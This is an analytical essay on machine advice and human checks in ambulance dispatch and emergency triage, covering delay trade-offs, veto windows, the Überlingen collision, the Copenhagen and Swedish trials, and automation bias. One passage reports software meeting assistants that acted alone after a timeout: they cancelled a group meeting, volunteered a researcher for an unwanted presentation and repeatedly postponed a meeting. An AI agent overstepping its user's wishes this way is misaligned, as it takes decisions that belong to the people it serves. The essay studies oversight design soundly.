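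*Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever* (2025) tabulates studies of how delay affects mortality. In one, with 3,219 patients, mortality was higher than in the fastest group for patients who waited three to six hours, not clearly different for those who waited six to 24, and higher for those who waited longer than that. Delay alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. Another study, of 1,001 admissions, tried cut-offs at one, two, three and four hours and found no significant difference at any of them.

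*Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival* (Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of emergency calls in general, covers 115 studies with 691,056 patients. It finds too little evidence to link response time with survival, and the certainty of that evidence is very low. Hansen and colleagues suggest that response time may not matter much for the vast majority of ambulance missions. That is plausible, but the studies they reviewed can't show it, because three quarters are about cardiac arrest and most of the rest are about trauma.

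The review's pooled odds ratio for cardiac arrest is 1.02, which would mean no effect, with a plausible range from 0.86 to 1.21. The pooling probably explains why this appears to contradict the slopes above. Some of the studies measured the effect per minute and others compared patients above and below a cut-off, and their results differed so much that the average has little meaning. The review also mentions a positive correlation in some small groups of patients, but the plausible ranges for all five groups it analysed include no effect.

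### When the sickest patients get help first

A study of ambulance response times can get the effect of delay backwards. Suppose crews reach 100 critically ill patients in six minutes and 30 of them die, while they reach 900 stable patients in fifteen minutes and nine die. Comparing the death rates, 30% for fast responses and 1% for slow ones, would make speed look harmful. Suppose also that 40 of the critical patients would have died if crews had taken fifteen minutes. Delay would then cause ten more deaths among them, but the comparison hides this because crews went faster to the patients who were more likely to die.

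Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and Hansen and colleagues name it as a main limitation of their review, in which 113 of the 115 studies were observational. Researchers can adjust for severity only to the extent that it was recorded. *Prehospital time and mortality in polytrauma patients* adjusts for age, other illnesses, consciousness and injury severity, and finds no link between prehospital time and death. But that time includes the crew's work at the scene, and a crew may have stayed longer because it was keeping someone alive, so the result isn't evidence that a slow dispatch is harmless.

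Studies can also overestimate the harm from delay. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* (Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of 936 emergency calls about cardiac arrests. About 10.5% of patients survived when the dispatcher recognised the arrest within 60 seconds, and 7.1% survived when it took longer. From this difference, Byrsell and colleagues calculated that recognising every arrest within a minute would have saved 25 more people. The same calculation for chest compressions gave 73, which is more than the 66 people in the sample who survived.

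That second estimate depends on the 31 patients who got compressions within 90 seconds, about six of whom survived. Both estimates assume that the late patients would have done as well as the early ones if their compressions had started as early. But dispatchers may take longer because the patient is still gasping, which sounds like breathing, or because the caller can't move him, so the late patients may well have had different chances from the start.

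Nobody can ethically make patients wait, so these problems will remain. The stroke trials come closest to solving them because they assigned the drug at random, which allows treated patients to be compared with similar untreated patients who arrived equally late. For cardiac arrest, one point a minute is a reasonable working figure and ten points is an extreme one.

### A break-even rule

A human check is worth its delay if the harm from the errors it prevents is greater than the harm from the wait:

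(machine's error rate − error rate after the check) × cost of an error > harm per minute × minutes waited

Each quantity is an average over all the cases that go to the checker, including the ones where the machine was wrong. The harm from an error and the harm from waiting have to be in the same unit, such as lives or money.

Suppose a program raises 1,000 alerts for cardiac arrest, 18% of them are correct, and a person takes 20 seconds to confirm each one. Suppose also that the chance of survival falls by ten percentage points a minute. The 18% and the 20 seconds come from a Copenhagen trial by Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, and the ten points are only for illustration. Each of the 180 patients in real arrest waits a third of a minute and loses 3.3 percentage points, so the wait leads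 to about 6 more deaths (180 × 0.033). Acting at once would prevent those deaths but send a needless response to the other 820 callers.

Acting at once and waiting for the check are equally good if 820 needless responses do as much harm as the loss of 6 lives, or about 1/137 of a life per response. Acting at once is better if a needless response does less harm than that, and waiting is better if it does more. Changing a single input moves this threshold a long way.

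| Change to the example | Lives lost to the check | Needless responses avoided | Acting at once pays if a needless response costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 820 | 1/137 of a life |
| 5% of alerts are right | 1.7 | 950 | 1/570 |
| 40% of alerts are right | 13.3 | 600 | 1/45 |
| The check takes 5 seconds | 1.5 | 820 | 1/547 |
| The check takes 60 seconds | 18 | 820 | 1/46 |
| Survival falls 5.5 points a minute | 3.3 | 820 | 1/248 |
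| Survival falls 1 point a minute | 0.6 | 820 | 1/1,367 |
| The checker also makes mistakes | 9 | 738 | 1/82 |

In the last row, the checker is no longer assumed to be perfect. She cancels 90% of the false alerts but also 10% of the real ones, so 18 patients get help two minutes late.

The 6 lives are the most that acting at once could save compared with a twenty-second check. If survival falls by a more realistic one percentage point a minute, acting at once saves one life in about 1,700 alerts. Even that assumes that only the alert could have started the response. A dispatcher will sometimes have recognised the arrest already, or will do so during the twenty seconds, and may be able to confirm an alert while taking the address. However, the check may take minutes if the checker is on another call.

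Whether 1/137 of a life is a lot depends on the consequences of a needless response. If a health service values a life at £1 million, 1/137 of a life is worth £7,300 and 1/1,367 is worth about £730. An ambulance journey surely costs less than the first figure, but may not cost less than the second. The larger problem is that an ambulance on a needless journey cannot go to anyone else.

If the main harm is to other people in cardiac arrest, the steepness of the survival curve doesn't affect the comparison, because it applies equally to them. Only the total delay matters. Acting at once spares 180 patients a 20-second wait, or 3,600 seconds in all, which is about 4.4 seconds for each of the 820 needless responses. So if one needless response in a hundred made another arrest patient wait an extra seven and a half minutes, acting at once would do more harm than good. A service with spare ambulances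 will seldom reach that point, but one that regularly runs out of them easily could.

For a sepsis alert, the rule usually favours the check. The adjusted difference in *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* amounts to roughly two percentage points of mortality. Even if a single hour of delay accounted for all of that, a ten-minute check would raise a patient's risk of death by under 0.4 points. Twenty seconds of delay in cardiac arrest, at one point a minute, adds about the same risk, but a clinician can find out far more in ten minutes than in twenty seconds.

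The rule also works on single calls if the program gives each one a probability. Suppose a needless response does as much harm as losing a thousandth of a life. If survival falls ten points a minute, it's better to act at once on any call with more than about a 3% chance of being a real arrest. If it falls one point a minute, the threshold rises to about 23%, so the program's average alert, which has an 18% chance of being real, should wait for the check. It's uncomfortable that the decision depends so heavily on this rate, because nobody has measured it well.

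### Acting first, or waiting only so long

Many services can take a provisional action while a person checks the alert, so real patients lose no time and each false alert leads only to an aborted start. If an aborted start does a tenth as much harm as an unneeded full response, approval before action is the better choice in the original example only when an unneeded full response does harm equal to more than about 1/14 of a life.

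Sending an ambulance and then recalling it still carries risks. Hansen, Rehn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ambulance and Helicopter Response Times in Emergency Medical Services* that driving fast and breaking traffic rules endangers patients, crews and the public. Someone must also be responsible for recalling crews, or they will complete unnecessary journeys.

The design works because a crew can turn back. When a program recommends less help, the equivalent is to keep the call at its original priority until a person agrees to lower it.

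A veto window gives a person a chance to intervene before the system acts. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels of automation, ranging from a person doing everything to the computer acting and ignoring the person. In the adapted version that most researchers use, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer goes ahead, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person.

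Levels 5 and 6 can look identical on a quiet night, when someone answers every alert within seconds. When nobody answers, the patient at level 5 waits until the checker is free, while at level 6 the ambulance leaves when the veto window closes. The window limits the delay, but it also lets through every false alert that arrives while staff are busy. If the checker cannot end the window early by agreeing, every real patient has to wait for all of it.

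How long a window should be depends on how quickly the value of acting falls with time. In their 1991 work on reasoning under time pressure, Eric Horvitz and Geoffrey Rutledge treated an action's utility as dependent on when someone takes it, so further thought has to improve the decision by more than the action loses in the meantime. The utility of sending help drops with every second for a cardiac arrest but hardly changes for a sprained ankle. Horvitz and two other colleagues later proposed that a program should hand a decision to a person whenever the expected utility of doing so is higher than that of acting alone.

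Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, argue that a single handover of a decision to a person is too rigid, because the person may never answer. They learned this from software assistants that managed meetings for their research group. When an assistant was unsure whether its user would attend, it asked the user and waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

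Their remedy is to plan a sequence in advance. They write "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then act" as H(5)A, and they calculate what a sequence is worth from four things: the quality of each party's decision, the chance that the person has answered by a given moment, a waiting-cost function W(t), and the cost of any step that buys more time. A decision at time t is worth its quality minus W(t). For a plan that asks a person and acts at a deadline T, the expected value is:

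∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(person) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q(machine) − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and Q is the quality of a decision. The first part covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest. The machine should eventually take back control of the decision if, at some point, the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the gap in quality between the person's decision and its own.

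If the cost of waiting does not accelerate and an answer is equally likely in every coming minute, a person who was worth asking is worth waiting for indefinitely, because waiting another minute is always at least as worthwhile as it was when the question was sent. A deadline makes sense only when the cost accelerates or when silence suggests that an answer is less likely to come soon. In a control room, silence usually does suggest this. Likewise, a clinician who hasn't answered an alert after twenty seconds is probably talking to someone else and may be for several minutes.

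In the cardiac arrest example, suppose survival falls by one percentage point a minute, and the checker answers in 20 seconds four times out of five but is otherwise busy for five minutes. Per 1,000 alerts, waiting for her every time loses about 2.3 lives. Acting at 20 seconds if she hasn't answered loses 0.6 lives and causes 164 needless responses, while acting at once loses no lives to delay but causes 820 needless responses. The 20-second deadline is the best of the three if a needless response is as bad as losing between about 1/1,100 and 1/98 of a life. This wide range probably contains the true value for many services.

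Scerri and colleagues also explain why their five-minute limit failed. In their model, the limit works well when the machine decides about as well as the person, and badly when the person's decision is worth ten times as much, as it can be for an important meeting. No single plan did well in every situation. Users took about five minutes to answer at a desk and an hour on a handheld device, so the best plan changed when the user left the room. A dispatch system has better information than those assistants had because it can track which staff are on a call, and it could skip the question when nobody is free. Their evidence comes from office meetings and assumed costs, so it supports the structure of the model more than any particular deadline.

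They also let the machine take a step that gives the person more time to answer, such as postponing the meeting by fifteen minutes. In dispatch, sending a crew provisionally has the same effect. In their analysis, such a step is most useful when the person is moderately likely to answer. The extra time is unnecessary if she will almost certainly answer and wasted if she almost certainly won't. The machine may also repeat the step too often. One assistant postponed the same meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time.

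### When the person and the machine disagree

All these designs leave open what staff should do if a person and a machine give them opposite instructions at the same moment. An air collision in 2002 shows the danger of leaving this unsettled. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

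BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigators, describes a mid-air collision between a Tupolev and a Boeing. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, then instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One man in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended, but reported this to Zurich only 13 seconds before the impact. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's first instruction to descend, killing all 71 people on board.

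BFU lists the Tupolev crew's decision as an immediate cause, but it also blames incomplete and partly contradictory rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines. In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, Albright (2012) writes that American regulations clearly required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while the international rules did not address the question. He adds that there had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board nearly collided in almost identical circumstances.

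TCAS could work only if every crew gave it the same precedence, because each instruction was based on the other aircraft following its own. The crews would probably have avoided this collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. In the second case, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev went below it. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's view that TCAS's design requires crews to follow its instructions, even if that means departing from the controller's orders.

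An ambulance control room, like a cockpit, needs one rule that everyone on shift knows, but that rule need not let the machine prevail. In the last seconds before a possible collision, TCAS measures the other aircraft's position more directly than a controller looking at a radar screen, whereas a dispatcher has often heard something in the caller's voice that the program has not scored. Without a shared rule, a clinician may cancel an ambulance while a dispatcher relies on the program to keep it moving. San Diego County's dispatchers had this kind of confusion.

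For dispatch, a sensible rule would be that either the program or a person can raise a call's priority at once, but only a person who has spoken to the caller or listened to the call can lower it. Patients then don't have to wait for a disagreement to be resolved. The drawback is more over-triage, since a false alarm from either the program or a person is enough to send a crew, and a service already short of ambulances may not be able to handle the extra calls.

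## What dispatchers and triage nurses do with machine advice

A rule for settling disagreements between staff and the program helps only if staff pay attention to the program. Two randomised trials in ambulance control rooms have tested whether they do, with different results. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who saw alerts about cardiac arrest behaved almost exactly like dispatchers who didn't. In Sweden, staff who saw a risk score followed it about four times in five and became somewhat better at identifying the sickest patient.

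### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's control room takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, software analyzed these calls and recalculated every second the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Whenever the probability crossed a fixed threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. The system displayed an alert prominently on the dispatcher's main screen for one group and logged it without showing it for the other. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once. Blomberg and colleagues later checked the calls against Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to see which patients had actually been in cardiac arrest.

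Most of the 5,242 calls in the trial were false alarms, and 654 were real cardiac arrests that qualified for the main comparison. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers coached callers through chest compressions about equally often, in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of calls with a hidden one. The best evidence that the alerts mattered little is that dispatchers who saw one recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later, while those whose alert stayed hidden recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared.

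The alerts may still have been useful. Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the counts puts the plausible effect of the alerts between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7, and a gain of 4 would be worth having.

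Dispatchers recognised so many arrests in the trial because it included only those that the software had flagged. The software was down for about a quarter of incoming calls. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were arrests, and it detected 85.0% of these (about 940), while dispatchers recognised 77.5% (about 860). If dispatchers recognised 92% of all the flagged arrests, as they did in the trial, those account for the whole 860, so they recognised hardly any of the arrests that the software missed. This estimate is rough because the trial left out some flagged arrests, but Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the same pattern: dispatchers and software missed the same patients, and the software missed fewer. This weakens the case for relying on people to catch what a program fails to flag, at least when both have only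 the phone call to go on.

The software's weakness was false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were right, compared with 55.8% of the calls that dispatchers themselves identified as cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers would have found 54 more arrests if they had acted on every alert. They had missed 22 of these despite seeing the alert, and the other 32 were in the group whose alerts were hidden. Dispatchers would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest found.

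The number of extra ambulances is that low because dispatchers were already sending a full response to nearly two thirds of the 4,283 false alarms, presumably because those patients sounded very ill. The previous section's break-even example, with 820 needless responses per 1,000 alerts, therefore overstates the extra journeys in Copenhagen, which would be about 290 per 1,000 alerts.

Sending 28 ambulances for one arrest may be worthwhile. If recognising an arrest raises the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, roughly the gain associated with bystander CPR in the Korean registry data, the 54 arrests would mean about five more survivors in sixteen months, or about 280 extra ambulance journeys per additional survivor. The true number of journeys per survivor is probably higher, because dispatchers gave compression instructions in only about two thirds of the calls they handled.

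Nobody has studied why the dispatchers made so little use of the alerts. Hildt thinks they plausibly had too little training and too little trust in a program that gave no reasons, and also mentions the false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues regret not training them more. The false alarms are probably enough to explain it. A dispatcher who had heard nothing alarming had good grounds to doubt a program whose alerts were wrong four times in five, and one who did suspect an arrest was about to act anyway. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 hospital nurses in Timișoara, Romania, found that alert fatigue was the factor most strongly linked to wanting to override such tools, but it measured what nurses intended, not what they did.

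### A risk score in Sweden

In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a risk score improves decisions about who gets the next ambulance when patients outnumber ambulances. Their trial, MADLAD, ran in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions with about half a million people and 32 ambulances at the busiest times. It covered adults whom a dispatch nurse had rated as needing an ambulance without lights and sirens. These patients usually have to wait because the control rooms hold an ambulance back for more urgent calls.

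When an ambulance came free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on a screen, and a computer assigned the comparison between them to one of two groups. In one group, the screen marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange otherwise. In the other group, the screen showed no marker. In both groups, the dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient.

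The model behind the marker used 2,367 pieces of information, including answers to triage questions and individual words in the nurses' notes. It estimated the chance of four events: an abnormal first assessment by the crew, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The score weighted them 4:2:1:1.

Spangler and colleagues judged the choices by NEWS 2, an early-warning score that hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, because the model had learned to predict those four events and judging by them would have favoured it. NEWS 2 adds up points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, which the crew measured on arrival. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score or to one who tied for it. Because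 ties counted, picking patients at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

Staff without the risk score were correct in 62.5% of 585 comparisons, 6.8 percentage points better than chance. With it, they were correct in 68.3% of 660, 12.6 points better than chance. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the score (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63).

| Measure | With the score | Without it | Planned in advance? |
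|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest patient went first, by NEWS 2 | 68.3% | 62.5% | Yes, the main outcome |
| Sickest patient went first, by the four events (Uppsala only) | 69.6% | 63.0% | Yes |
| Average NEWS 2 gap between the patient who went first and the others | 1.08 points | 0.62 points | Yes |
| Patient with the highest risk score went first | 80.9% | 54.0% | Yes |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 96 seconds | 202 seconds | No |
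| Median dispatch time, patient who went first | 29 minutes | 32 minutes | No |
| Median dispatch time, all patients | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | No |

The main result is borderline statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues filled in missing vital signs with partly random estimates, and they report that changing the random starting point can determine whether the result is significant. The NEWS 2 gap between patients was larger with the score, but not significantly (P = .086).

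The trial also stopped early, with 1,245 of the roughly 1,500 comparisons it needed, because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but it left the trial with less power to detect an effect.

Before any exclusions, the computer had put 969 comparisons in the group with the score and 876 in the group without it. A fair random draw would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers pressed the button again when no score appeared. Their software was designed to keep repeated comparisons of the same patients in the same group, but a dispatcher who added a patient could get a new draw. They excluded 250 comparisons because a patient later withdrew and another 350 because no ambulance left before the next attempt. Of those 350, 200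 had started in the group without the score. If dispatchers tried again mainly when the choice was hard, that group lost its hardest cases, and the trial understates the benefit of the score. Whatever the effect on the results, the repeated attempts suggest that these dispatchers wanted the advice.

The faster dispatch is the most striking difference in the table, but it came from an unplanned analysis. It is still plausible, since staff conferred in both groups and a score could have shortened the discussion. The machine seems to have sped up the human check, whereas the usual worry is that the check causes delay. However, the gain went to the patients who were chosen first, and the median for all patients stayed at 45 minutes, because a score can change the order of the queue but not the number of ambulances.

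NEWS 2 is also an imperfect measure of who needed help first. Crews measured vital signs later for patients who had to wait, and a patient's condition can change in half an hour. The trial did not test whether the score saved lives.

Several things might explain why staff followed the advice in Sweden but not in Copenhagen. Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they had to choose between patients. Following it took no extra resources, since one ambulance went out whichever patient they picked. In Copenhagen, accepting an alert meant sending an ambulance and a doctor, and the alerts were usually wrong. Swedish staff also had more room to improve. Because the trials differ in all these ways, they can't show which difference mattered most.

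Swedish staff followed the score about as often when the marker was orange (80.3% of cases) as when it was red (81.7%), even though the model's choice would have been correct less often when it was orange (67.4%) than when it was red (78.5%). Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, a service could point to the roughly one case in five where staff chose differently as evidence that people make the decisions. Those choices may not have helped patients, since an unplanned analysis suggests that always following the score would have been correct 72.2% of the time.

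### Triage software in emergency departments

Hospitals have produced more studies than control rooms, but few of the hospital studies are as strong. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 comparative studies from 2010 to 2025. In four studies of adults, the models had a combined score of 0.874 for spotting critical illness or deterioration, where guessing would score 0.5. This means they ranked a patient who became critically ill or deteriorated above one who did not about 87% of the time. In the four studies with a direct comparison, the models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative.

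A hospital cannot work out from a good ranking alone how many patients the software will miss at the cut-off it uses. Ashour and El-Banna modelled this and estimated that, per 10,000 visits, AI-supported triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. That is three or four false escalations for each extra critically ill patient caught, far fewer than Copenhagen's 28 ambulances. But the estimate depends on their assumptions about how common critical illness is and where hospitals set the cut-off. They conclude that the studies do not establish better outcomes for patients.

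*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest study of a tool in daily use. It covers three American emergency departments, where software predicts the risk of critical care, emergency surgery and admission from information that the triage nurse already collects. Within seconds the software recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with a short explanation, and the nurse can choose another. Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before its introduction with the 180 days after, a total of 170,723 visits. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and they attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes.

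The share of patients whom nurses rated as low-urgency (levels 4 and 5) also rose, from 23.9% to 35.4%, and those patients could go to faster treatment areas. The increase could reflect better sorting or widespread under-triage. Telling which would require knowing how many of these patients turned out to be seriously ill, but the economic analysis covers only time and money and refers to an earlier paper for patient outcomes. The number of visits also rose by 9.6%, which Levin and colleagues attribute to the time the tool saved. The tool's introduction began in May 2021, though, so recovery from the pandemic may have contributed. Some members of the team work for Danaher and Radiometer, companies with a commercial interest in such tools.

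The most dramatic claim about outcomes comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), which compared Infermedica, a commercial AI triage program, with two standard paper-based methods in 18,000 patients at a public hospital in Istanbul, 6,000 for each method. Patients in the Infermedica group waited less, and 4.4% had complications, compared with 10.3% under the Manchester Triage System, which is widely used in Europe. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower.

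These results are too good to rely on. The study left out the most unstable patients, so it is hard to see how triage alone could prevent so many deaths among the rest. Boğa calls the study randomised in some places and observational in others, and the ethics committee's approval is dated seven months after data collection ended. The Infermedica group also had the most patients in the "good risk" category, which Boğa defined by vital signs and symptoms in the same way for every group. The simplest explanation for the results is that the Infermedica group was healthier to begin with.

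A study at Mount Sinai in New York compared triage nurses' predictions of which patients would be admitted with those of a model trained on past visits. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals took part. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. The model identified 70.8% of the patients who needed admission, and the nurses 64.8%. Combining the two sets of predictions did no better than the model alone. Admission is an imperfect measure of urgency, because a stable patient may need a bed and a patient in severe pain may go home. Still, the finding is consistent with results from Copenhagen, where dispatchers recognised few of the cardiac arrests that the software missed.

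### Wrong advice and people in a hurry

Although Copenhagen's dispatchers ignored advice that was sometimes right, experiments in other parts of medicine show people accepting wrong advice, an automation bias that can be severe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones. The researchers planted far more errors than a hospital would knowingly tolerate, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to bad advice, not how often they would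 get it.

Time pressure is the obvious concern in an emergency. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI program's estimates. They had a time limit for half of the images. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made large errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for a genetic test.

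On average the program brought the estimates closer to the truth, but in 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer that agreed with the program. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the first report of the experiment, counts 38 correct judgments that became wrong with the program and 29 wrong ones that became correct, so the number of wrong calls at the threshold rose slightly. Some of the 38 may have been ordinary inconsistency, since an expert who estimates 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without the program, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without it.

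When the experts changed a correct answer, hurrying them made the resulting error larger because they moved further towards the program's estimate. It did not make them change correct answers more often. Experts relied on the program less if they had more experience or had been more confident when answering on their own.

Other studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one finding in each direction. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure used an AI's advice less well and were less accurate, while people who stood to lose money took 40% longer to make their first decision. None of these people were handling emergency calls. A dispatcher might follow a program more because she has no time to think, or notice it less because she is listening to the caller,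 and what happened in Copenhagen looks more like the second.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Laws that rely on people to correct machines have a problem if people ignore good advice and accept bad advice. Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this argument before any of the Swedish results were available. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. They include the GDPR, a Canadian rule requiring a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and a Washington State law allowing agencies to use facial recognition in important decisions only with "meaningful human review".

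Each of these rules lets a government use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that this condition protects people only if the overseer can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot do this reliably. The rules then do harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe and let agencies and software companies shift the blame to the front-line worker. By oversight he means a person's judgment about a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score, not public control over whether to use the algorithm at all.

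Machine advice could shift blame onto dispatchers. In 22 calls in Copenhagen, a dispatcher failed to recognise a cardiac arrest that the software had flagged on her screen. Each miss would look like negligence at an inquest, although the software had raised more than four false alarms for every correct one.

Green proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. For a dispatch service, this would mean testing before launch whether clinicians who check a program's decisions catch its mistakes.

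In the more recent trials, Swedish staff with a score chose better than staff without one, so a person working with an algorithm can do better than a person alone. That is a good reason to give dispatchers a score, but it does not show that they can correct it. The unplanned analysis suggests that staff changes made the score's choices slightly worse on average, and Mount Sinai's nurses added no measurable improvement to the model. Although the trials were not designed as replies to Green, their evidence favours Green on the narrow question of whether people catch a machine's errors.

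A better reply is that oversight can be improved. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, both derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). Green could accept that people may oversee a machine better with help, since his proposal asks agencies to show that their form of oversight works. The traffic light also moves part of the job to other machines, and it would fail whenever all the models made the same mistake.

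Lawmakers have answered part of his criticism by naming automation bias as a danger in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal when he wrote. But the article does not require an ambulance service to show that its staff catch errors, which was his main point.

Control-room staff also make valuable judgments that Green's argument does not address. Before they asked for a score, the Swedish dispatchers set aside comparisons in which the ambulance's distance from the patients mattered, or in which a patient was outdoors in the cold or already had health-care staff with them. Oversight is also easier to test in an ambulance service than in a court. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have offended if released, but an ambulance crew measures the patient's vital signs within the hour, so the service could find out whether its human checks work.

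### Automatic action, better alerts or better training

Blomberg and colleagues' estimate of 54 more arrests is the strongest argument for letting software act on its own, but nobody tested that arrangement. The estimate assumes that dispatchers would recognise every arrest the software flagged and respond as they normally do. Software that sent an ambulance automatically would get it there sooner, but a dispatcher who did not believe the alert would not start coaching the caller through chest compressions any sooner.

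A provisional dispatch fits these results better, because the dispatcher would keep questioning the caller while the crew was on its way. Copenhagen would have sent about 1,500 extra crews in sixteen months, roughly three a day across the region, and could have turned some of them back.

The Swedish trial's 72.2% figure is weaker evidence for automatic action than it appears, because it covers only patients who could safely wait and only the comparisons left after dispatchers had removed the complicated ones. Full automation would need software with information about distance, weather and bystanders, or a person who had it. The gain over staff who had the score was about four percentage points, but this comes from an unplanned analysis of a trial whose result was borderline.

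The evidence for better alerts is stronger. It comes from the physicians' trial and the contrast between the two control rooms, although neither is conclusive. Advice seems to work when it arrives as staff are making a decision they would have to make anyway. Showing the model's confidence is not enough, as the red and orange markers in Sweden made almost no difference. The physicians' traffic light worked better, but the physicians were judging written cases with no caller on the line.

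More accurate software would help most in Copenhagen, where false alarms were the main problem. Blomberg and colleagues say making the alerts more specific should be a priority. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more real arrests, so the improvement has to come from a better model. Their model dates from 2018, and models have improved a great deal since then. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, against 55% for physicians. That model worked from written records, which are much easier to interpret than a panicking caller on a poor line.

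Training is the remedy people suggest most readily, but it has the least evidence behind it. Neither dispatch trial compared staff who had more training with staff who had less. In the physicians' trial everyone had been trained in AI, and the group without the traffic light still did worse. It is also unclear what to teach. Copenhagen's dispatchers relied on the software too little and the radiologists relied on it too much, so a course that only raises or lowers trust will fix one problem and worsen the other. Dispatchers might learn more by replaying their own service's calls, including false alarms and missed arrests, to see which kinds of call the software gets wrong.

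## Recording overrides and judging whether they helped

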